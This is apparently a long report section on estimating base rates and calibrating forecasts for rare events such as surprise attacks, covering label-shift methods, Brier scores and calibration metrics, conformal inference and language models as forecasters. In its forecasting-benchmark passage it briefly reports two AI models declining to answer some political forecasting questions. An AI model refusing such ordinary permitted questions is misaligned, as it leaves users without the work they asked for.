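A warning system may need a new base rate long before anyone can confirm which of its alerts were real. If only the base rate has changed, which is called label shift, the system can estimate the new rate from unconfirmed alerts. A sensor that works as before will alert more often when attacks become more common, and the system can use the size of the increase to estimate how much more common they are. Doctors can use this method to track a disease. For something as rare as a surprise attack, it needs far more data, and a far more precisely known false-alarm rate, than a warning staff is likely to have.

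### Correcting for a known base rate

Developers often train a classifier on data with many more attacks than the real world contains, because otherwise it would see too few to learn from. Its scores are then too high in normal use. Suppose 10 percent of the training examples were attacks, the real base rate is 1 percent, and the classifier gives today a score of 0.80. That score means odds of 4 to 1. The prior odds in the training data were 1 to 9, so the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 36. With real prior odds of 1 to 99, the posterior odds are 36 to 99, a probability of about 0.27. In general,

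corrected odds = odds from the score × (new prior odds / training prior odds)

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the same correction for any number of classes. The correction multiplies each class's score by its new base rate divided by its training base rate, then rescales the results to add up to one, without retraining the classifier.

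If half the training examples were attacks but the real base rate is 0.001, the correction lowers a score of 0.99 to 0.09. It also magnifies small errors in extreme scores. If a classifier gives 0.995 when it should give 0.99, the likelihood ratio doubles and the corrected probability rises from 0.09 to 0.17.

The way developers balance the training data can also distort the likelihood ratio. Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, shows that dropping quiet examples at random leaves the ratio unchanged on average. Creating artificial attacks by interpolating between real ones distorts it unless there are a great many real ones.

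### Working back from the share of alerts

When nobody knows the new base rate, the simplest estimate comes from how often the classifier alerts. Real and false alerts together make up

alert share = base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

so that

base rate = (alert share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

If a classifier with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 alerts on 5.85 percent of days, the base rate is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1 percent.

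Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this to any number of classes. They use labelled data to estimate a confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier predicts each class for each true class. They then count its predictions on the new, unlabelled data and solve the resulting equations for the new base rates. Their motivating example is a pneumonia detector that is trained in August, when 0.1 percent of patients have the disease, and flags 5 percent of patients in January.

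The method requires that each class still produce the same kind of data, that the training data include every class that can appear later, and that the matrix be invertible. With two classes, the last condition means that the hit rate and the false-alarm rate differ. The classifier can otherwise be biased or badly calibrated, because the calculation uses only its measured error rates.

### The expectation-maximization procedure

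The confusion-matrix method reduces each score to an answer, so a score of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99. Saerens and colleagues wanted to use the scores themselves. Their expectation-maximization procedure (EM) goes as follows:

1. Start with the training base rate as the first guess.
2. Correct the score of every new example, using the current guess as the new base rate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities. The average is the next guess.
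4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Each round makes the new data at least as probable as before under the estimated base rate. Suppose the classifier above was trained with a base rate of 10 percent, so that it gives a score of 0.67 on days with an alert and 0.012 on days without one. If alerts occur on 5.85 percent of days, the estimate falls from 10 percent to 5.0, then 3.4, then 2.6. It eventually settles at 1 percent, which agrees with the first method, but is still at 1.3 percent after ten rounds. Five rounds were always enough in the first experiment Saerens and colleagues ran, where the smaller class made up at least 10 percent of the data. Stopping after five rounds here would overstate the threat.

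In that experiment they trained a neural network on 500 artificial examples of each of two classes, then tested it on data with different class proportions. When the true rate was 10 percent, EM estimated 14.7 percent on average and the confusion-matrix method 18.1 percent. On three medical data sets with a true rate of 20 percent, EM came closer on two and the confusion-matrix method on one. Correcting the scores with EM's estimate raised the share of correct diagnoses on the diabetes data from 67.4 to 76.3 percent. Correcting them with the true rate raised it to 78.3 percent.

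These are good results for diagnosis, but an error of nearly five percentage points would be nearly 50 times a true rate of 0.1 percent. EM also depends more on the quality of the scores. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) note in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that it can miss the true rate unless the classifier's probabilities are calibrated for every class. In earlier comparisons they cite, EM was the more accurate of the two methods after the scores were recalibrated, which requires labelled outcomes.

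### Too few attacks to count

The sensor in the running example has a hit rate of 0.95, a false-alarm rate of 0.01 and a base rate of 0.001. In a year of daily readings it should produce about four alarms, on average 3.65 false and 0.35 real. The base rate estimated from that year of readings has a standard error of 0.006, six times the base rate.

In about 43 percent of years there will be three alarms or fewer. This is fewer than the staff would expect from false alarms alone, so the formula gives a negative base rate. The usual remedy is to replace a negative estimate with zero, as *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) does, following Lipton and colleagues. In a warning system this would bring back the permanent zeros that Schweitzer's office had to replace by hand.

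A prior over the base rate prevents this. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026), a paper on image recognition, uses a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two classes. Its method has a setting that controls how much weight new data get relative to the prior. With so few alarms, a sensible setting would leave the prior almost unchanged after a year.

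Even a large change in the base rate would take a long time to detect. If a border dispute made attacks ten times as likely, the sensor's alarm rate would rise from 1.1 to 1.9 per hundred days. The evidence of a change would take, on average, about three years of daily readings to reach 20 to 1, and by then the dispute would probably be over. A system that watched 1,000 similar sites, with independent alarms and the same base rate, could collect as much evidence in little more than a day. The method therefore suits frequent events at many places, such as attempts to break into computer networks, much better than it suits a single decision to go to war.

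Saerens and colleagues found that cutting the new data from 1,000 examples to 100 made little difference. But the rarer class made up 20 percent of that data, so even the small sets contained 20 examples of it. At a base rate of 0.001, nine out of ten sets of 100 days would contain no attack at all.

A separate problem is that the hit rate is uncertain when there are few labelled attacks. *From matrix inversion to constraints* calculates a range rather than a single figure for the ratio of each class's new rate to its rate in the training data. When a class is very rare in the labelled data, the upper limit of its range is loose, and in extreme cases there is none.

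### How decoys imitate a rising threat

Both estimators assume that the false-alarm rate has stayed the same. Return to the classifier with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and suppose the adversary puts out decoys that raise the false-alarm rate to 0.07 without the staff noticing. The true base rate is still 1 percent. The alert share becomes

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.07 = 0.0783

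and the estimated base rate becomes (0.0783 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 3.3 percent. The threat appears to have more than tripled, although nothing about it has changed.

The error then carries over into every alert. With the inflated base rate and the old false-alarm rate, the system gives an alert a 0.38 probability of being real, up from 0.15 before the decoys. The correct probability has fallen to 0.11, because the decoys made each alert weaker evidence.

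An improvement to the sensor can cause the opposite error. If new software cuts the false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.04 and nobody updates the confusion matrix, the alert share falls to 4.86 percent. The estimated base rate is then below zero, and the system operates as if the threat had disappeared.

The staff cannot detect either mistake from the alert share alone, since any share between 5 and 90 percent fits some base rate exactly. Saerens and colleagues and Lipton and colleagues both offer statistical tests for whether the base rate has changed, but these tests also assume a label shift, so the decoys would look like a real increase. Graded scores contain more information. If decoys typically score 0.6 and real preparations 0.9, the new scores will not match any mixture of scores from past attack days and quiet days, and the staff can see that something other than the base rate has changed.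 This check would miss decoys that score the same as real preparations.

In *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, Lecestre (2025) proves that the error of maximum-likelihood estimates, the kind EM computes, depends on how much of the new data is contaminated and not on what the contamination looks like. A few bizarre readings therefore cannot ruin the estimate. In the decoy example, however, contamination of about 2 percent moves the estimate by 2.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the base rate during an epidemic but large if the base rate is 1 percent. Lecestre also leaves the harder case, in which an adversary chooses which readings to corrupt, for future work.

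The rarer the event, the more precisely the staff has to know the false-alarm rate. For the sensor in the running example, an unnoticed rise from 0.010 to 0.011 doubles the estimated base rate. But the earlier record of 300 quiet days only narrowed the false-alarm rate to a range whose width is 25 times the base rate. Engineers could keep measuring the false-alarm rate with identical sensors at friendly sites where no attack preparations are possible. These measurements would reveal a software fault but not the effect of decoys, which the adversary would place only on its own territory.

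### Updating after every reading

The original versions of both methods produce one estimate from a batch of new data. Online label-shift methods revise the estimate as readings arrive. In *Online Label Shift*, Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023) apply the confusion-matrix formula to each reading separately, smooth the results, and use the smoothed base rate to correct the classifier's next score.

The smoothing is essential because estimates from single days are not possible rates. For the classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.05, a single alert gives an estimated base rate of 1.12 and a single silence gives −0.06, though these estimates average to the correct rate over many days. Baby and colleagues use algorithms that average over long periods when the rate seems steady and over short ones when it seems to be changing.

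They also prove a regret bound. Regret is the extra loss a method builds up compared with a rival that has better information, in this case one that always knows the current base rates. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) had already linked regret to how much the base rates change, but according to Baby and colleagues it needed a mathematical condition, convexity, that many classifiers violate. Their own bound works for any classifier that outputs probabilities. Leaving out constants and logarithms, for a fixed number of classes and a fixed confusion matrix,

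total regret ≤ T^(2/3) × V^(1/3) + T^(1/2)

where T is the number of readings and V is the sum of all changes in the base rates. Dividing by T gives the average regret per reading, which shrinks towards zero if the base rates settle down. It shrinks slowly, though. For a fixed V, halving the first term takes eight times as many readings. Baby and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

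The guarantee requires the confusion matrix to be known and fixed, so it no longer holds when decoys appear. It can also hold for a matrix estimated from training data, but the number of readings it covers then grows only with the square root of the number of training examples, so covering 1,000 readings could take on the order of a million labelled examples.

A system can also have low regret and be useless for warning. In the running example, the probability of an attack after one alarm is only 0.087. If missed attacks and false alarms count equally, the best choice after that alarm is to predict a quiet day. A system that never warned anyone would then have no regret compared with one that knew the base rate. The regret bound is useful to warning staff only if the loss reflects the much greater harm of a missed attack.

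Alsulaimawi's bound allows different weights for the two errors. The headline result is that regret grows no faster than the square root of T × log T, but the full bound has two more terms that grow in proportion to T, one for errors in the likelihood ratios and one for drift in the base rate. The proof also requires the error in the likelihood ratios to be smaller than a constant times the square of the lowest possible base rate. If that rate is 0.001, its square is one in a million.

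### What the recent experiments tested

Alsulaimawi's online method keeps the classifier's likelihood ratios fixed and moves the alert threshold as its estimate of the base rate changes. The tests used tables of biological and medical data and altered the proportion of rare cases in the test set to be four times higher or lower than in training. The F1 scores below combine the share of alerts that are real with the share of real cases caught, and a perfect score is 1.

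| Data set | Rare cases in the test | No correction | Confusion-matrix method | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast proteins | 1 in 8 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Yeast proteins | 1 in 115 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Mammography | 1 in 12 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Mammography | 1 in 169 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Correcting for the base rate clearly helps, and most of the gain comes from making any correction at all. The yeast data contain only about 50 rare cases, so the scores at a base rate of 1 in 115 are based on very few of them.

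In a separate test, the rate of rare cases jumped from 3 to 12 percent, and the online estimate took about 30 to 50 readings to catch up. With one reading a day, that would be a delay of one to two months. The estimate would probably also be too high in a warning system, because part of it is the share of recent readings that look more like the rare class than the common one. In the worked example, this share is 5.85 percent when the true base rate is 1 percent.

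Alsulaimawi also tested what happens when the assumptions fail. Adding moderate random noise to the mammography measurements lowered the F1 score from 0.82 to 0.61, and heavy noise lowered it to below 0.35. When the classifier's predicted probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average, the online method performed worse than the confusion-matrix method.

*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) tested an online form of EM on photographs from 100 classes, measuring error by KL divergence, which is zero when the estimated class proportions are exactly right. In one of the harder settings, the paper's batch method had an error of 0.079 and its online method 0.108, compared with 0.190 for ordinary EM and 0.145 for the confusion-matrix method. These differences hardly affected classification, since all four methods labelled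 about 63 percent of the images correctly. When some classes were much rarer in training, the confusion-matrix method's error rose to 2.264 and its accuracy fell to 45 percent, while ordinary EM had an error of 0.339 and an accuracy of 53 percent.

The formula Hu and Barria used to build these test sets puts the rarest class at about 0.08 percent of the images, close to the base rate in the running example. But their scores cover all 100 classes together, so a method could get the rarest one badly wrong and still score well.

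Zhang, Batista and Kanhere report that their method consistently beat EM on two standard image datasets with ten classes each. The method first estimates the class proportions from the classifier's most confident predictions, then works through the less confident ones and updates the estimate after each. It is poorly suited to warning systems. In the worked example, the most confident predictions are all "quiet", so the first estimate of the base rate is zero and no later alert can change it.

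None of these experiments shows that a method can track a single event with a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The rarest event in Alsulaimawi's main results occurs once in 169 cases. The study also lists a dataset of card transactions, about 1 in 580 of them fraudulent, but omits it from the main results. The altered test sets also kept the data within each class as it was in training, and an adversary with decoys has good reason to change that data.

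## Measuring and restoring calibration when events are rare

To find out whether its probabilities are right, a warning staff has to compare them with what happened. Weather forecasters do this every day, but attacks are so rare that collecting enough outcomes for a fair test can take decades. Their rarity also means that a warning system can make serious errors with little effect on the usual scores.

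### Calibration and discrimination

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, a 2026 paper on language-model forecasting, gives the formal definition of perfect calibration. In words, for every probability q that a forecaster uses,

P(event happens | forecast = q) = q

Discrimination is separate from calibration. It is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

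Foster and Hart (2023) illustrate the difference between calibration and usefulness with a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100 percent before each wet day and 0 percent before each dry day. Another says 50 percent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Likewise, a warning system that gives a 0.001 probability of attack every day is calibrated if the base rate is 0.001, but it is useless because the system's forecast never changes in response to an alarm.

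### How the usual scores behave

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, use the standard decomposition:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

uncertainty = b × (1 − b)

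discrimination = (1/N) × sum over k of N_k × (o_k − b)²

calibration error = (1/N) × sum over k of N_k × (f_k − o_k)²

Here b is the base rate, N is the number of forecasts, N_k is the number of forecasts with probability f_k, and o_k is the share of those N_k forecasts for which the event happened. Foster and Hart's two forecasters both have a calibration error of zero, but one has a Brier score of 0 and the other 0.25.

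A reliability diagram groups similar forecasts into bins and plots how often the event occurred in each bin against the bin's average forecast. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Analysts often use ten bins of equal width.

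The table shows these measures for the sensor in the running example, with a hit rate of 0.95, a false-alarm rate of 0.01 and a base rate of 0.001. The values are calculated for an unlimited number of days, so random variation does not affect them.

| Forecast after an alarm | Forecast after silence | AUC | Brier score | ECE, ten bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00100 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.00100 | 0 |
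| 0.087 (correct) | 0.00005 (correct) | 0.97 | 0.00092 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.00046 | 0.97 | 0.00093 | 0 |
| 0.87 | 0.00005 | 0.97 | 0.0076 | 0.009 |

AUC depends only on how the forecasts are ranked, so it is the same for the last three rows even though the last one overstates the danger tenfold when there is an alarm. The Brier score penalizes that error. But it hardly separates the correct forecasts from those of a system that gives an attack zero probability every day, because nearly all of the score is the uncertainty term, which no forecaster can change.

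ECE is the least informative of the three here. The forecasts 0.05 and 0.00046 are both wrong, but they fall in the same 0 to 0.1 bin, where their errors cancel. The tenfold overstatement adds only 0.009 because alarms occur on 1.1 percent of days. A reliability diagram with the same ten bins would show each of the first four systems as a single point near zero. Narrower bins and a logarithmic axis would help, but the bin for alarms would fill slowly.

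*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) calls ECE "the most criticised metric", partly because the result depends on the number of bins. The review also lists maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, as possibly useful for safety. Maximum calibration error would expose the tenfold overstatement, but it is very sensitive to the placement of the bins. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that rare events have little effect on the Brier score, which can lead people to prefer naive systems.

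Over short periods, the Brier score can rank a worse system above a better one. In a year without an attack, every alarm is false, so a system that correctly assigns a 0.087 probability of attack after an alarm scores slightly worse than one that ignores the sensor. This happens in roughly two years out of three.

Conflict forecasting has a similar problem. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes HydraNet, a neural network on the platform of ViEWS, an early-warning system for political violence. Over 36 test months, HydraNet had Brier scores of 0.012, 0.004 and 0.007 for three types of violence, while a benchmark that assumed no change had 0.010, 0.005 and 0.006. These scores are too close to show whether the network would be useful for warning, and they average over mostly peaceful cases.

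### Three thousand quiet days

Suppose a staff wants to show that the daily base rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the rate were exactly 0.001 and days were independent, the probability of n days without an event would be 0.999^n, which drops below 5 percent at n = 2,995. The staff therefore needs about 3,000 event-free days, or a little over eight years, to rule out a rate of 0.001 or more with 95 percent confidence. In general, n event-free days give a 95 percent upper limit of about 3/n on the daily rate.

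A single event during that time raises the requirement to about 4,700 days, or 13 years. The days may not be independent either. If each set of preparations lasts ten days, a base rate of one dangerous day in 1,000 means one new set of preparations every 10,000 days. The staff would then need about 30,000 event-free days, or 82 years, and few adversaries stay the same for that long.

Checking the forecasts themselves takes even longer. The staff would need around 190 alarms to measure, to within four percentage points, how often an attack is really in preparation when the system gives a probability of 0.087. The sensor produces four alarms a year, so this would take nearly 50 years.

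The usual solution is to combine data from many places or many kinds of event. Watching many similar sites shortens the wait for enough events, as it does when estimating the base rate, but the risks are not independent if one government decides whether to attack all of the sites. Combining different kinds of event, such as elections, ceasefires and troop movements, provides outcomes much faster, but it tests the forecaster's general habits and gives little evidence about the probabilities given for surprise attacks, because a forecaster can be well calibrated between 0.1 and 0.9 and still be wrong by a factor of ten at 0.001.

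### Outcomes that come late or not at all

These calculations assume that somebody eventually finds out what happened on each day, but the outcome of an intelligence forecast is often unclear. Mandel and Barnes could not clearly determine the outcome of about 20 percent of the numerical forecasts they collected, usually because the forecasts were worded too vaguely.

Secret preparations are harder still, and the ones that come to light are not a random sample. Suppose a sensor detects 70 of 100 preparations, and investigators confirm all 70. Of the other 30, 15 end in an attack and the adversary abandons 15 without being discovered. The staff knows of 85 preparations and calculates a hit rate of 70/85, or 0.82, when the true figure is 0.70. When the sensor detects nothing, the staff will therefore be too confident that no preparations are under way.

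The delay in learning outcomes is easier to deal with. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked AI systems questions whose answers were already known, but had them forecast as of July 1, 2026, and let them search only material published before that date. A separate language model screened each web page and withheld 16 percent of them. This method gives results at once, and a warning staff could use it to replay old crises. But a model may have learned the outcome of a famous crisis in training, just as the people who replayed the Cuban missile crisis in 1967 already knew its outcome from the newspapers.

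Some warnings prevent the event they predict. If a government sees a warning and reinforces its border, the adversary may call off the attack. Suppose a system gives a 0.5 probability of attack on 100 occasions, and 50 of them would end in an attack if nobody responded. If the response deters 30 of those attacks, only 20 take place, and the system looks overconfident although its probabilities were right. If engineers then rescale 0.5 to 0.2, officials may stop responding, and half of the next set of warnings will end in an attack.

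*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes the same feedback in financial markets, where published forecasts can change the outcomes. A warning can also cause the attack it predicts, if it prompts a defensive mobilization that frightens the adversary into attacking.

The staff can reduce the problem by defining the event as preparation for an attack instead of the attack. A warning doesn't change whether the adversary was preparing when the staff issued it, though a cancelled attack leaves less evidence of preparation. The staff can also forecast what will happen if the government does nothing, and record what the government did. Such conditional forecasts are hard to score. If the government responds to every serious warning, nobody observes what would have happened if it had done nothing. Of the 3,881 judgments that Mandel and Barnes examined, 15 percent were conditional,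 and the study left them out.

### Well-calibrated analysts

Mandel and Barnes's study is one of the best sources on how well intelligence analysts forecast. The forecasts came from 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit between March 2005 and December 2011. Internal versions of their reports included a numerical probability for each forecast, but the finished reports did not. Outside experts determined the outcomes, and 1,514 forecasts were clear enough to score.

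The AUC was 0.94, and 94 percent of the forecasts were on the right side of 0.5. The Brier score was 0.074, which is the uncertainty (0.240) minus the discrimination (0.182) plus the calibration error (0.016). The forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20 percent for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Counting ambiguous outcomes as partly right or wrong raised the Brier score only to 0.090.

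The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult or important questions. Events they called likely happened more often than they said, and events they called unlikely happened less often. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the same researchers later studied 3,622 forecasts, converting verbal probabilities such as "likely" into numbers in 2,013 of them. Those forecasts also showed very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence.

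However, most of these forecasts were not of rare events. An uncertainty of 0.240 means that about 40 or 60 percent of the events happened. The analysts also chose from nine values, and the lowest above zero was 0.1. They couldn't express a probability of 0.01 or 0.001, so we can't tell from the study whether they could have distinguished between the two.

### Rescaling the scores

If a forecaster is consistently too cautious or too bold, a formula can correct the stated probabilities. Mandel and Barnes used

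t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

where f is the original forecast and t the corrected one. This raises the odds to the power a, so values of a above 1 make forecasts more extreme. With a = 2.2, the typical gap between forecasts and frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Platt scaling, a standard method in machine learning, also multiplies the odds by a constant. The base-rate correction from the previous section is the special case in which a = 1 and only the constant changes.

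The researchers chose 2.2 using the same forecasts they then corrected, and they advise other organizations to study their own records before copying it. Copying it could be disastrous for rare events, because the formula would turn the correct 0.087 after an alarm into 0.0056. Mandel and Barnes also tried a simpler version that moved each forecast to another value on the analysts' scale, which changed 0.1 to 0. One of their example forecasts gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, and with the simpler version the government would have received a forecast that this was impossible.

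Rescaling also keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. Choosing the value of a requires observed outcomes, and at a base rate of 0.001 per day, ten attacks would take 27 years on average to occur. Even ten attacks are a weak basis for that choice.

### Calibration against any sequence

If a system sets its daily probability without randomizing, an adversary who can predict that probability could make the forecasts miscalibrated by attacking on exactly the days when it is below 0.5. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who randomizes can bring the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies arbitrarily close together, whatever the sequence of events.

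One way to do this is to allow only certain forecasts, such as 0.30 and 0.31, and record how often the event follows each. Suppose the event has happened more than 30% of the time after forecasts of 0.30 and less than 31% of the time after forecasts of 0.31. The forecaster chooses between the two with a weighted coin. If the event then happens, calibration gets worse at 0.30 if that was the forecast, but improves at 0.31 if that was the forecast. If the event doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. An adversary who can't predict the coin therefore can't choose an outcome that is sure to make calibration worse.

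This theorem guarantees little that a warning staff needs. The forecaster can achieve calibration without knowing anything about the adversary, which Foster and Hart say casts doubt on calibration as a standard. An adversary could wait ten years and attack once. A system that gave a probability of about 0.0003 every day would be calibrated over that period but would give no warning on the day of the attack.

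These randomized strategies also converge slowly. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that their error shrinks in general no faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts. Ignoring constants, reducing the error to 0.001, which is still as large as the base rate, would take a million days of daily forecasts. Above all, the forecaster has to record each day's outcome, which is impossible if preparations stay secret for months.

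### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal methods give a set of possible answers instead of a probability. For example, a system might predict that between 40 and 55 aircraft will be at a base tomorrow. For such ranges to contain the true number 90 percent of the time, the system makes them wide enough to have covered 90 percent of its past errors. This works if the future resembles the past, which it won't after a distribution shift.

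Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the width after every outcome:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, such as 0.1, and α_t is the miss rate the system uses to set the width of the range on day t. The error err_t is 1 if the truth fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ controls how fast α_t changes. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the next range slightly.

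The guarantee holds for any sequence of data. After T days,

|observed miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (T × γ)

With these settings and α_1 = 0.1, the limit is about 181/T, so the miss rate is certain to be within 5 percentage points of the target after ten years of daily forecasts and within 1 point after 50 years.

In practice, the adaptive method can do much better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès tested it on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, aiming for ranges that contained the actual value 90 percent of the time. Measured over moving two-year periods, the method stayed close to that target for all 12. A version with a fixed α clearly failed on four of the stocks, including Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis.

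Choosing γ involves the same trade-off as choosing a forgetting factor. A large step adapts quickly but makes the ranges swing between too wide and too narrow. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists several later methods that address the slow adaptation of small steps.

Conformal prediction's guarantee covers the average over all days, so its ranges could fail on exactly the days before an attack. The method also makes little sense for a yes-or-no question about a rare event. "Quiet" is right on 99.9 percent of days, so the method would have to exclude it on about one day in ten, for no good reason, to bring its miss rate up to a target of 10 percent. It is much better suited to quantities that someone can count the next day, such as aircraft at a base. *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*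 (2026) applies the method to conflict.

The formula also can't set the next range until err_t is known. If the staff treats unconfirmed days as successes, α_t rises every day and the ranges keep narrowing, no matter how many errors remain undiscovered.

### Language models as forecasters

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically tied with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. A system by the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters on prediction-market questions. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objects that the forecasters receive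 the market price for these questions, and that none of the 527 tested had reliably beaten it.

Accuracy doesn't ensure calibration. Wang and colleagues tested eight recent models on 287 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-6 Astra, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.110, compared with Astra's 0.058. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts were spread evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance. So Astra's score is no evidence of miscalibration, but Opus's probably is.

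Searching for information improved calibration for seven of the eight models. But on geopolitical questions it produced little or no average gain in accuracy, perhaps because the news before an event is mostly commentary and competing predictions. Two models also declined to answer some of the political questions, which would be a serious fault in a warning system.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap between ranking and calibration. They showed models a series of real experimental results and asked for the probability that a related biological hypothesis was true. Half of the hypotheses were true. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.75. But the models' probabilities were too low overall, and their Brier scores were no better than if they had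 always answered 0.5.

Igoe and colleagues trained a much smaller open model with a reward based on the Brier score. This training largely fixed the model's calibration and raised its discrimination to at least the level of the frontier models. When they trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, calibration carried over but discrimination did not. They suggest that calibration may have carried over because half of the hypotheses in every area were true. There is no reason to expect a model trained on such data to be calibrated where one day in 1,000 is dangerous.

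Studies of rare escalations are less encouraging, though the models they tested are old. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. GPT-4o never predicted an escalation, so it missed all five, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model that used eleven numbers about recent events, and no country names, caught all five but also raised about 17 false alarms. Llama, the other language model in the study, predicted escalation in every case from the most neglected conflict zones.

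More capable models may not solve the problem of calibration when events are rare. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked 28 models to forecast the future of simulated worlds in a strategy game. The more capable models had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions, but they did worse when they had to give a full range of values far ahead, because they put the upper end of the range too high. They expected rapid growth to continue and did not allow enough for a sudden reversal.

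The same pattern appeared in data on measles, Covid-19, house prices and hyperinflation. In one forecast of Brazilian inflation, Claude Opus 4.6 identified currency reform as a possible end to the crisis but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. A military build-up can also grow quickly and then stop, so a staff that scores only "attack or no attack" forecasts could miss this fault. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) used a more suitable format, in which participants forecast the number of deaths in armed conflict and the uncertainty around it.

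Language models seem most useful when combined with other forecasts. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best single model had a Brier score of 0.095 on 4,974 questions, compared with 0.076 for a recalibrated external forecast. Combining the two lowered the score to 0.073. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) similarly reports that its system did worse than prediction markets, but that combining the two did better than the markets alone. For a surprise attack, there may be no good external forecast to combine with a model's.

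### Do their revisions follow Bayes' rule?

Igoe and colleagues also checked whether models changed their probabilities by the right amount after each experiment. They compared the change in log-odds with how much more often the hypothesis turned out to be true. A slope of 1 means revisions are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means they are too large. Every model had a slope below 1, and the lowest was 0.13, for the small open model before training. If that model multiplied the odds by 100, the outcomes justified multiplying by only about 1.8. Training raised the slope to as much as 0.89. Some models also gave more weight to evidence they saw first.

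Correcting such revisions after the fact is the same as Murphy's tempering, with the slope as the power. Murphy's best power, 0.35, would be consistent with either a model that overreacts to evidence or one that counts it twice.

Other research has found the opposite error. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compared models' forecasts with the community forecast on the website Metaculus before and after a news story. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) summarizes the models' revisions as typically too conservative and inconsistent. Both findings can be true, because the studies judged revisions differently. The Metaculus community had access to all the news, so it should have moved further than a model that was given one article, while Igoe and colleagues judged revisions by what turned out to be true.

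Models also respond to whether evidence is worded as hearsay, which matters for warning systems because intelligence reports consist largely of things that someone said. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a statement about an everyday scene, followed by a sentence that made it more or less likely. On average, the models moved their probabilities 16 to 29 percentage points in the right direction. When "someone said that" came before the new sentence, 13 of 15 model configurations moved 2 to 9 points less. Some discount for hearsay is sensible, and Jhang has no data on how large it should be. But in several configurations the phrase also made models more likely to move in the wrong direction, which is harder to defend.

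Some tests of a model's reasoning don't need outcomes, which makes them attractive for rare events. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses the fact that a Bayesian's average future probability must equal the current one:

average of posterior, given the prior = prior

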